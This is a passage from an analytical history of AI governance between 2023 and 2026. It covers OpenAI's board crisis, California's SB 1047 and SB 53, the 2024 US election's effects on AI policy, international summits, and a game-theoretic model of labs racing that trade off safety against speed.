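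*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". In a leaked memo from the week Altman was dismissed, OpenAI also denied that its safety practices had anything to do with the decision. But safety was part of the reason the directors cared so much about honesty. Sutskever told the jury that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, and McCauley said the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi".

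These accounts are compatible. The directors thought they could not supervise Altman, and they expected supervision to matter more as the models improved. They did not accuse him of releasing a dangerous model. A Reuters story at the time linked the dismissal to a supposed breakthrough called Q*, a model that had learned to do mathematics. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) found that people betting on the question thought Q* existed but had nothing to do with the dismissal. The reasons the directors later gave under oath support the bettors' view.

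### From Friday to Wednesday

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and made Murati interim chief executive. On Friday they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave the public no examples. Brockman, whom they had also removed from the board, resigned from the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that nobody ever gave him a clear explanation.

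By Saturday major investors were pressing the board to reverse its decision, and Altman was discussing a return (Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy, in *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go*). The directors were meanwhile considering a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled the other three directors being more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because of what he called practical obstacles.

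OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her answer made sense for a charity meant to benefit humanity, which can fulfil its purpose by closing a dangerous business. But she was speaking to people whose jobs and savings depended on that business. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but didn't think they applied that weekend.

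On Sunday Murati was planning to rehire Altman, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs and said it would hire colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati signed first, though her complaints had helped lead to Altman's dismissal. Toner testified that Murati had waited to see which side would win, without realising that the outcome depended on her.

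Sutskever signed on Monday. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. He told the jury that he had stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and at first hadn't known about Microsoft's plan. He called his change of mind a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt to save the company (Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026)). He also had a large shareholding, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, but said in his deposition that he hadn't worried about losing it.

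Sutskever's reversal made Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo's position much harder to defend, because he had written the case against Altman. It did not formally decide the matter, since they still had three of the four remaining votes. If Sutskever had an even chance of changing sides, and doing so raised Altman's chance of returning from 50% to 70%, his choice explains about 4% of the variance in whether Altman came back.

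The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday, and OpenAI announced it early on Wednesday, East Coast time. Altman returned under a new board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

Employees had strong financial reasons to want Altman back. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year, and buyers were unlikely to pay that much if its leaders left. Microsoft's offer also let employees sign the letter without much fear of unemployment. As more people signed, refusing became more awkward and riskier. Many employees were no doubt sincerely loyal to Altman or angry about how the board had treated him, and the signatures alone don't show how much each motive mattered.

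### How open the outcome was

People bet on Altman's return before it was decided, so hindsight did not affect their odds. The largest contract was on Polymarket, a website where people bet with cryptocurrency. It paid out if he became OpenAI's chief executive again by the end of the year.

| Time | News | Odds of his return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saturday 18 November | The board has just dismissed him | "Probably not" within a year, on another market |
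| Around Sunday night | The board chooses Shear | 10% |
| Monday, midday | Microsoft has made its offer and staff are signing the letter | 18% |
| Monday afternoon | Private negotiations continue | 48–53% |
| Late Monday | Bloomberg reports intensive talks to bring him back | 55% |
| Wednesday morning | OpenAI announces a deal | About 98% |

The Saturday entry comes from the blog post *Yesterday OpenAI fired its CEO*, and most of the other odds come from CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023). The last figure is calculated from CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023), which reported that a trader who had paid 46 cents a share was up 114%.

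Even after most of the staff had threatened to leave, traders put the chance of Altman's return at little better than even, so Microsoft's money had not obviously settled the matter by Monday. But the traders were reacting to public news, and Murati had private information. Early on Monday, when the public odds were still low, she texted Microsoft's Kevin Scott that they were "close to having the board resign".

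The market was also small, with only 225 traders ever using the contract, according to Struct, a website that tracks such bets. Alongside the 55% for Altman, a second, even thinner market gave Shear a 68% chance of being chief executive at the end of the week. Both prices could be right only if there was at least a 23% chance that Shear would last the week and Altman would replace him before the end of the year. Traders may have believed that, or too few may have been paying attention to correct one of the prices.

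The contract also covered only whether Altman would return, a narrower question than who would win. If he had moved to Microsoft with 700 colleagues, bets on his return would have lost, but he would still have been leading most of the people who built GPT-4. The odds show that Altman's job title and OpenAI's survival were uncertain, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the board could have kept control of the technology.

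### If the board had explained itself

The directors could have published the main complaints on Friday, with examples, and briefed Microsoft beforehand. Employees would then have had to weigh specific accusations against their own experience of Altman, and some would surely have hesitated before signing. Murati's account of the model review might have worried the safety staff in particular.

But the memo was a weak basis for a public case. Sutskever had not checked much of it, as OpenAI's lawyers later showed in only part of an afternoon. A full account would also have exposed Murati as a source while she was running the company, and the directors could have been sued over any mistakes they published. Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience. A more experienced board might have hired an outside lawyer to investigate first, although Altman would then probably have found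 out and begun to organise his defence.

If there was a 30% chance that the board would explain itself fully, and Altman had a 40% chance of returning if it did and a 65% chance if it didn't, then whether the board explained itself accounts for about 5% of the variance in whether he returned. Murati's public support for the board could have mattered more. She managed much of the staff and could have told them that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. If there was a 35% chance that she would do so, and Altman had only a 30% chance of returning if she did, her choice accounts for about 11% of the variance.

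The complaints eventually became public. Toner described them in a podcast in 2024, and she, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati repeated them under oath before Musk lost his case in 2026. Altman kept his job. Gerrit De Vynck of the Washington Post told Bennett and Holmes that OpenAI's big investors and current directors all supported him, and that they were "all making a lot of money". This suggests that the facts alone were not enough to remove him, but the evidence is limited because by then the board was friendlier to him and OpenAI was far more valuable than in November 2023.

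### If the board had held firm

On Tuesday, the three remaining directors could have refused to resign. Neither investors nor employees could vote them out. They would have kept the charity, the OpenAI name, the trained models and Shear, who was willing to run the company.

The board would have had trouble keeping much of OpenAI if the staff had followed Altman to Microsoft. OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in the company since 2019, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's existing models, so Altman's group could have continued working with them there. The board would have had to find another supplier of computing power while OpenAI's owners and customers watched the staff leave.

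Some employees who signed the letter were probably bluffing, since signing was easier than changing jobs. If only half of the 700 signers had left, about 420 people would have remained, enough to run a serious laboratory. But the most sought-after researchers would have found it easiest to leave. Murati testified that Google DeepMind and Musk's company were already trying to recruit them, and on Monday she asked Nadella for a public statement so that OpenAI would not lose people to "Demis or Elon".

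The merger with Anthropic was the board's best chance of replacing both its managers and part of its staff. It meets the minimal-rewrite rule because the two sides did discuss it, but CoinDesk relays a report that Dario Amodei turned the offer down. One complication was that bankruptcy lawyers by then controlled FTX's shares in Anthropic. A merged company would also have needed somebody to pay for its computers. Amazon and Google, which had just agreed to invest heavily in Anthropic, might have wanted the same influence over the merged company that Microsoft had over OpenAI.

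A charity's board can outlast its staff and its investors, but it may be left in charge of very little. The market implied a 55% chance that Altman would return. If OpenAI was 97% likely to remain a frontier developer through 2024 with him and 25% likely without him, then whether he returned explains about 56% of the variance in whether it did. Most of GPT-4's builders would probably still be training frontier models for some large commercial backer either way. If the chance of that was 95% with his return and 90% without it, his return explains less than 1% of the variance in that outcome.

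Losing the staff might still have caused a useful delay. A move to Microsoft would have interrupted projects for months, and a smaller OpenAI under its old board could have published research or warned governments about the risks. But the directors would have given up most of their influence over the leading models in return for a short delay.

### What became of the safety teams

The dispute was only partly about safety, but many people outside OpenAI saw it as an attempt by safety advocates to stop a successful company. Toner's remark about destroying the company and her link to Open Philanthropy made that view easy to believe. Two years later, OpenAI's lawyer was still asking Sutskever about the connections between Toner, Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky and Anthropic, and about an October 2023 article in which Toner had praised Anthropic. Sutskever had thought the article close to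 "obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, and at one point supported asking Toner to leave the board.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, told the jury that the new directors lacked the kind of safety experience their predecessors had. The crisis led directly to this loss of experience. OpenAI might well have added business people to its depleted board in 2024 anyway, but it had no obvious reason to lose Toner, McCauley and Sutskever at once.

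The research teams broke up more slowly. In July 2023 Sutskever and Jan Leike had started the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. In October OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. OpenAI offered Campbell, who worked on that team, the chance to look for another job there, but she left because she saw no way to continue the work she wanted to do.

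Commercial growth would have put these teams under pressure even without the crisis. In September 2022, before ChatGPT, Murati complained in writing that the company's main goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman didn't mind how it got there. ChatGPT then gave OpenAI millions of customers to serve and rivals to beat, and the product teams needed the same computers as the safety researchers. Google also moved its AI researchers closer to its products in 2023, though it had no boardroom revolt.

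The crisis probably had most effect on who left OpenAI and when. Sutskever had doubted Altman for a year before the vote, so he might have left eventually anyway. In his deposition he said he left because he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company. But he could hardly have stayed comfortably after trying to dismiss the chief executive, and when he left, the Superalignment team lost its most senior defender.

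If OpenAI was 80% likely to close that team by the end of 2024 after the crisis, and 35% likely to without one, the crisis had a large effect. How much luck this involved depends on what an observer could have known beforehand. An outsider in October 2023 might have given the board a 5% chance of dismissing Altman that year, in which case the crisis explains about 4% of the variance in whether the team closed. Someone who had read Sutskever's memo might have said 40%, which raises the share to about 20%.

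After 2024, employees who thought OpenAI was neglecting safety could still complain to managers or resign publicly, as Leike had and as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic in 2026. The board could still legally dismiss Altman, but any director considering this knew how quickly the staff and Microsoft had turned against the last attempt.

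## Vetoes, elections and the retreat from safety policy, 2024 to 2025

On 7 February 2024, less than three months after Altman's return, Scott Wiener introduced a bill that would have let the state of California do some of the work of supervising frontier developers, which OpenAI's board had tried to do within its own company. Wiener was a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Over the next two years, California's governor vetoed the bill, American voters chose a president who had promised to scrap Biden's executive order, and governments that had warned of catastrophe in 2023 began talking mainly about growth.

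### What SB 1047 would have required

Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. No model then on the market was known to qualify. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely, according to the official digest of the final version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

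Wiener called the bill a light-touch measure that put into law what the largest companies had already promised to do. This was a fair description of the safety plans and testing, but the companies had not promised to accept lawsuits from the state's attorney general.

*SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the campaign, suggests that chance played a small part in the bill's origin. Somebody asked the blogger's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to state senator Scott Wiener, and on the drive to his office she worked out what to say. Months later she heard that he had taken it to heart. The New York Times instead credited the "A.I. salons" that Wiener attended in San Francisco. Without that conversation, a curious politician representing the city would probably have heard the same arguments from somebody else.

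Three groups sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, cared most about the safety rules. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, so the bill included one.

In August Wiener weakened the bill. He removed criminal penalties for lying to the state and dropped a proposed new regulator. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes the most significant change, which Anthropic had requested. The attorney general could now sue only when critical harm had occurred or was imminent, not for careless practices beforehand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but did not endorse it.

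The Senate had passed the original version by 32 votes to 1 in May. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that the Assembly passed the amended version by 49 to 15 on 28 August and the Senate approved it by 29 to 9 the next day. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments made the bill milder. Early reports gave the Assembly vote as 41 to 9 because members there can add their votes after the roll call.

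### The lobbying and the veto

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules affecting national security and American competitiveness should come from the federal government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Eight Democratic members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, whose district covers most of San Francisco, called it "more harmful than helpful".

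The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the loudest campaign against the bill, but the Astral Codex Ten account suggests that the investor Ron Conway had more influence. When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway organised technology executives in his defence and gave $200,000. The account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, and says only that Conway "apparently" lobbied against it.

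Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union supported the bill. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose neutral wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Few of those in favour were likely to choose a governor on this issue, while the opponents included donors and party leaders whose support the governor would need for the presidential run he hoped to make.

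Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used for something risky. But he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and said the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

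In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's objection that the bill left out small models. Newsom had publicly worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry, and a bill that covered more companies would have had a larger one. Mowshowitz strongly supported SB 1047, so he was not a neutral judge of Newsom's motives. Newsom's later conduct is better evidence, because a year after the veto he signed a law that also applied only to the largest models.

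### How likely the veto was

In early September forecasters put the chance of a veto at around 50%. The post *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* asked why the figure was so high, given that Newsom vetoed only about 15% of the bills that reached him. People who had bet on a veto answered that this bill was unusual. One had never heard of Pelosi opposing a state bill by a California Democrat before. Their own estimates were 60% and 80%.

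At a technology conference on 17 September, Newsom made his remark about the chilling effect. Three days later, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* showed a 77% chance that he would veto the bill, 17% that he would sign it, and 6% that it would become law without his signature. That market used play money and had only a few dozen traders. Another Manifold market, which copied a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, showed a 23% chance that the bill would become law.

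The legislature could have overridden the governor with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate had enough votes, but the Assembly was five short. But California's legislators had not overridden a governor in more than forty years, and they did not try.

### What SB 53 kept

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help him find a better approach. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had campaigned against SB 1047. Their working group published its recommendations in June 2025, and *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents his next bill, SB 53, as putting those recommendations into law. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Pluribus News' *Newsom signs California AI safety bill* described the vetoed bill as "similar but broader".

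| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write it, follow it and publish it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
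| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down a model it controls | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious safety incidents | Report to the attorney general | Report to the state's emergency office |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Protected |

In a 2025 analysis, a California State Assembly committee noted that the bill had no shutdown rule. At that point, the bill only required a company to disclose whether it could still shut down its model.

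Suppose that in late September 2024 SB 1047 had a 25% chance of becoming law. If it had become law, the chance that California had a statute on catastrophic risks from frontier models at the end of 2025 would have been perhaps 97%. After the veto the chance might have been 60%, since Newsom had promised to act and Wiener was sure to try again. On those guesses, Newsom's decision explains about 12% of the variance in whether such a statute existed by then. For a statute with mandatory audits and a shutdown rule, chances of 95% if he signed and 10% if he vetoed seem reasonable, and the decision then explains about 63% of the variance. The veto delayed the law by a year and removed its strictest parts. California passed a separate framework for independent audits in September 2026.

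The delay also changed the politics of the decision. In his veto message, Newsom had cited the work of the American AI Safety Institute as a reason for patience. By September 2025, the Trump administration had renamed the institute, and Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from regulating AI. Newsom, a Democrat with national ambitions, now had something to gain by acting when the federal government would not.

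### Did the movement bring the defeat on itself?

In 2026 Joshua Achiam and Adrien Ecoffet, researchers who have both worked at OpenAI, argued over whether SB 1047 had been a mistake by the safety movement. The history gives some support to both answers.

The bill helped to organise its opponents. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped back a new political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who wanted strict AI rules. The bill's ban on risky releases and its shutdown rule had caused much of the alarm, including among programmers who share their models freely and feared liability for what strangers did with them. In June 2024 California State Assembly staff had tried to reassure them that the shutdown rule applied only to models a company controlled. After the veto Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, suggested that its supporters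 pursue audits, whistleblower protection and transparency separately, and predicted that something sensible would come of any of them. SB 53 is close to what he described, which suggests that a narrower bill might have passed in 2024 and made fewer enemies.

But Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had already listed "existential risk" among the ideas of his enemies in a manifesto in October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced the bill. Investors with that outlook would probably have fought a narrower bill too. A bill like SB 53 would also have lacked two advantages in 2024. SB 53 looked moderate partly by comparison with SB 1047, and the working group behind it existed only because of the veto.

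The fight over SB 1047 changed who was willing to work with the movement. People on the left had for years suspected AI safety advocates of working for the technology companies, but socialist magazines covered the bill sympathetically, which Astral Codex Ten described with some surprise. Ball worried that the movement would now join the unions and become an ordinary left-wing cause. It would have been a poor time to side with one party, because Republicans were about to win the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

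### The election of November 2024

Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris by 1.5 percentage points in the national vote and by 312 to 226 in the electoral college. Harris would have had exactly the 270 electoral votes she needed if she had also carried Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, which Trump won by 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 points. His leads in those states added up to about 230,000 votes, so she would have become president if 115,000 of his voters there, about 0.7% of everyone who voted in the three states, had chosen her instead.

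Forecasters expected the 2024 presidential election to be close. The statistician Nate Silver ran his final model 80,000 times, and Harris won 40,012 of those runs. Bettors on Polymarket gave Trump about a 60% chance. Few events with such large consequences for AI policy had odds so close to even, and AI had almost no influence on how people voted.

The election's consequences for AI were easier to predict than its result, because the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, saying it held back innovation. Trump repealed it within hours of taking office. In June 2025 his commerce secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and continued to study whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it paid more attention to foreign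 models.

If Harris had won the election, she would very likely have kept both the order and the institute, which she had announced in London in 2023. She could not have expected much from Congress. In May 2024, after months of expert hearings, a bipartisan group of senators led by the Democrat Chuck Schumer proposed spending $32 billion a year on research and left the safety rules for later. Republicans would probably have won the Senate even if Harris had narrowly won the presidency.

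With even odds for the election, the effects might look like this. The chances are rough judgements.

| Outcome at the end of 2025 | Chance if Harris wins | Chance if Trump wins | Share of variance due to the election |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developers must report their training and tests to the federal government | 80% | 3% | 61% |
| A federal body tests frontier models | 97% | 75% | 10% |
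| Congress has passed a binding law on frontier safety | 5% | 2% | Under 1% |

The 61% needs context, because Biden's order had never stopped a company from releasing a model. Its repeal mattered most because the government lost a basis for later policy. It would have learned from regular reports what to ask for next.

### Paris, London and Brussels

Trump's vice president, JD Vance, explained the new policy on 11 February 2025 at a summit in Paris, which followed those at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned Europeans against excessive regulation. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

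Before Americans voted, Emmanuel Macron's government had already planned a summit with much less about catastrophe. It had named the event the AI Action Summit and divided it into five themes, with safety under "trust". Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. If Harris had won, her government would probably have signed the declaration, and its representative would have been more polite about safety, but the summit would still have been mostly about investment.

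Britain and the EU are the obvious comparison for the American election, because both also moved towards growth and security, and neither elected Trump.

Some of that movement clearly began before Trump's election. Labour won the British election in July 2024 and asked Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit, for a plan to use AI across the economy. He delivered it a week before Trump's inauguration. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind, partly because of its technology rules. Weak growth worried both the British government and the Commission, regardless of who won in America.

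The timing of other steps suggests American influence. Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, two subjects that irritated the new administration. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but no bill appeared in 2025. British newspapers reported that ministers were delaying the bill partly to align with Trump, whose tariffs they hoped to avoid. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in the week of the Paris summit, though it denied acting under American pressure. In November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses.

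The three cases are therefore not independent, and we can't tell from them how far Britain and Europe would have moved if Harris had won. They do show that a retreat had begun without Trump. If Britain's chance of ending 2025 without a law on frontier models was 85% with Trump in office and 65% with Harris, the American election explains about 5% of the variance in that outcome. The EU also retreated less than its speeches suggested. Its duties for general-purpose models, which France, Germany and Italy had opposed in 2023, took effect on schedule in August 2025.

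### DeepSeek's timing

On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and nearly matched the best one OpenAI was selling. Anyone could download it. A week later, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia, whose chips American AI companies were buying in huge numbers, lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Trump called the release a wake-up call.

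The retreat from safety policy began before R1 could have influenced it. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day R1 was released, before Washington had noticed the model, and his party had promised the repeal six months earlier. OpenAI had also used competitiveness as an argument against SB 1047 the previous summer. Still, the release came at a good time for anyone arguing that safety rules would help China, since the Paris summit was three weeks away and a new administration was deciding its AI policy.

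The model itself was no accident. DeepSeek had shown a preview in November 2024, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced a comparable model on the same day as R1, making the two a close multiple in Merton's terms. Chance had more to do with the attention DeepSeek received. Its chatbot was free and displayed the model's reasoning, and journalists focused on a training cost of $5.6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of the underlying model, not staff, earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips.

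Suppose there was a 60% chance that a Chinese model would cause this kind of alarm before the Paris summit. Competition with China might have had an 85% chance of being the main argument against AI regulation in Washington by the end of February 2025 if the alarm came before the summit, and a 50% chance if it didn't. The timing of the alarm then explains about 14% of the variance in whether competition was the main argument by that date. If the chances were 95% and 85% by the end of the year, the timing explains about 3%.

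R1 also lent some support to Newsom's stated reason for his veto. The model it was built on used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold in SB 1047. The bill would have let the state revise the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum training cost would still have exempted a model trained so cheaply. This would have been a serious flaw if R1 had been capable of catastrophic harm, but nobody showed that it was, and the companies training the largest models were still likely to reach dangerous abilities first.

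### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main budget bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later said she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted no. Her vote would have defeated the bill that day, but the bill's managers would probably then have dropped the clause or persuaded somebody else, since they cared far more about the tax cuts.

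Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills can pass the Senate without the usual 60 votes. To satisfy the rules on budget bills, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas turned it into a condition for receiving federal money for broadband and AI, so a state could have kept its laws by refusing the money.

Opposition came from both parties. Forty attorneys general objected, and so did 17 Republican governors, who disliked having Washington overrule them. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect a state law that forbids AI copies of musicians' voices. On 29 June she agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years, with exceptions for laws of that kind and for child safety. Campaigners told her the exceptions were too weak, and she abandoned the deal the next day. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Cruz among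 the 99.

The clause came closer to surviving than the final margin suggests. There were 47 Democrats and independents in the Senate, so opponents needed four Republicans to strike it. They had Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Susan Collins, and could probably have found a fourth. But if Blackburn had kept to her agreement, they would have needed two more, and some Republicans who disliked the ten-year version might have accepted five years. Cruz's supporters voted to strike the clause only when they knew they had lost, because they had nothing to gain from being on record for a failed and unpopular measure.

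If there was an even chance that Blackburn would stand by the deal, and a moratorium was 60% likely to become law if she did and 10% likely if she didn't, her choice explains about 27% of the variance in whether it passed. Tennessee's music industry gave any senator from the state a reason to resist the moratorium, but it didn't determine whether she would accept Cruz's exceptions.

SB 53 might not have survived a moratorium, at least in a useful form, since California would have had to give up federal money to enforce it. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, supporters of the moratorium could have pointed to a much stricter law that was about to require audits, and they might have won the extra votes they needed. The veto may have helped protect the states' freedom to pass the weaker law.

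The vote is also a reason to doubt that AI safety had become an ordinary partisan dispute. The White House and most Republican leaders in Congress wanted fewer rules, but Republican governors and senators such as Hawley distrusted the technology companies as much as many Democrats did. In the California poll, most voters in both parties had supported SB 1047.

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn by attaching a similar clause to the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. The order exempted some subjects, including child safety. A president can't cancel a state law by himself, so the order's effect depended on judges and on how much the states feared losing the money. Eight days later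 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, on condition that legislators amend it to more closely match California's.

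## Company safety commitments under competition, 2023 to 2026

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, most large AI developers had already published a safety framework, the main thing the law required. In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, when no law required it, and promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, largely because it expected its rivals to keep training such models anyway. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to build a company around safety, so the withdrawal is a hard test of whether founders' beliefs can withstand competition.

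### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, gives a mathematical model of how teams that fear a disaster might still cause one. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

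A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

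Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- It becomes more likely to win, by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ.
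- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, so it loses ε/n.

Teams stop cutting corners when the gain from doing so, se/μ, equals the loss, 1/n. The safety level is then s = μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

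The same reasoning covers teams that know more:

| What each team knows | Safety the winner chooses | Overall chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | μ ÷ (en) | 1 − μ ÷ (en) |
| Its own capability, x | x ÷ (en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ ÷ [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ ÷ e, where Δ is its lead over the second team | 1 − μ ÷ [e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)^(n+1) ÷ [e(n + 1)μ^n] |

Safety can't go above 1, so the chance of disaster in the first row is zero once μ reaches en. The formula in the second row holds while μ is below en − e + 1. In the third row, the last term drops out when μ is below e. With μ = 1, the chances of disaster are:

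| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version of the model. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

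Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A leader who knows that a rival is just behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, while one who knows nothing can't react to a close race. They suggest that secrecy might therefore help in some situations, but note that it also makes it harder for teams to trust each other.

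The race model gives little reason to expect that worried founders will be careful, because every team in it already knows the danger and cares about avoiding it. A founder who thinks a rival would misuse AI has a high e, the model's measure of enmity between teams. Musk's fear of Google in 2015 and his co-founders' fear of Musk in 2017 were beliefs of this kind. When teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, doubling e halves the safety they choose, unless their incentives were more than enough for full safety.

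### Customers and other omissions

Armstrong and colleagues treat precautions purely as a delay, but customers often pay for them. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of their paper, made this point, arguing that teams would have to make their AI safe in at least some respects for it to be useful, and also suggested adding a government regulator.

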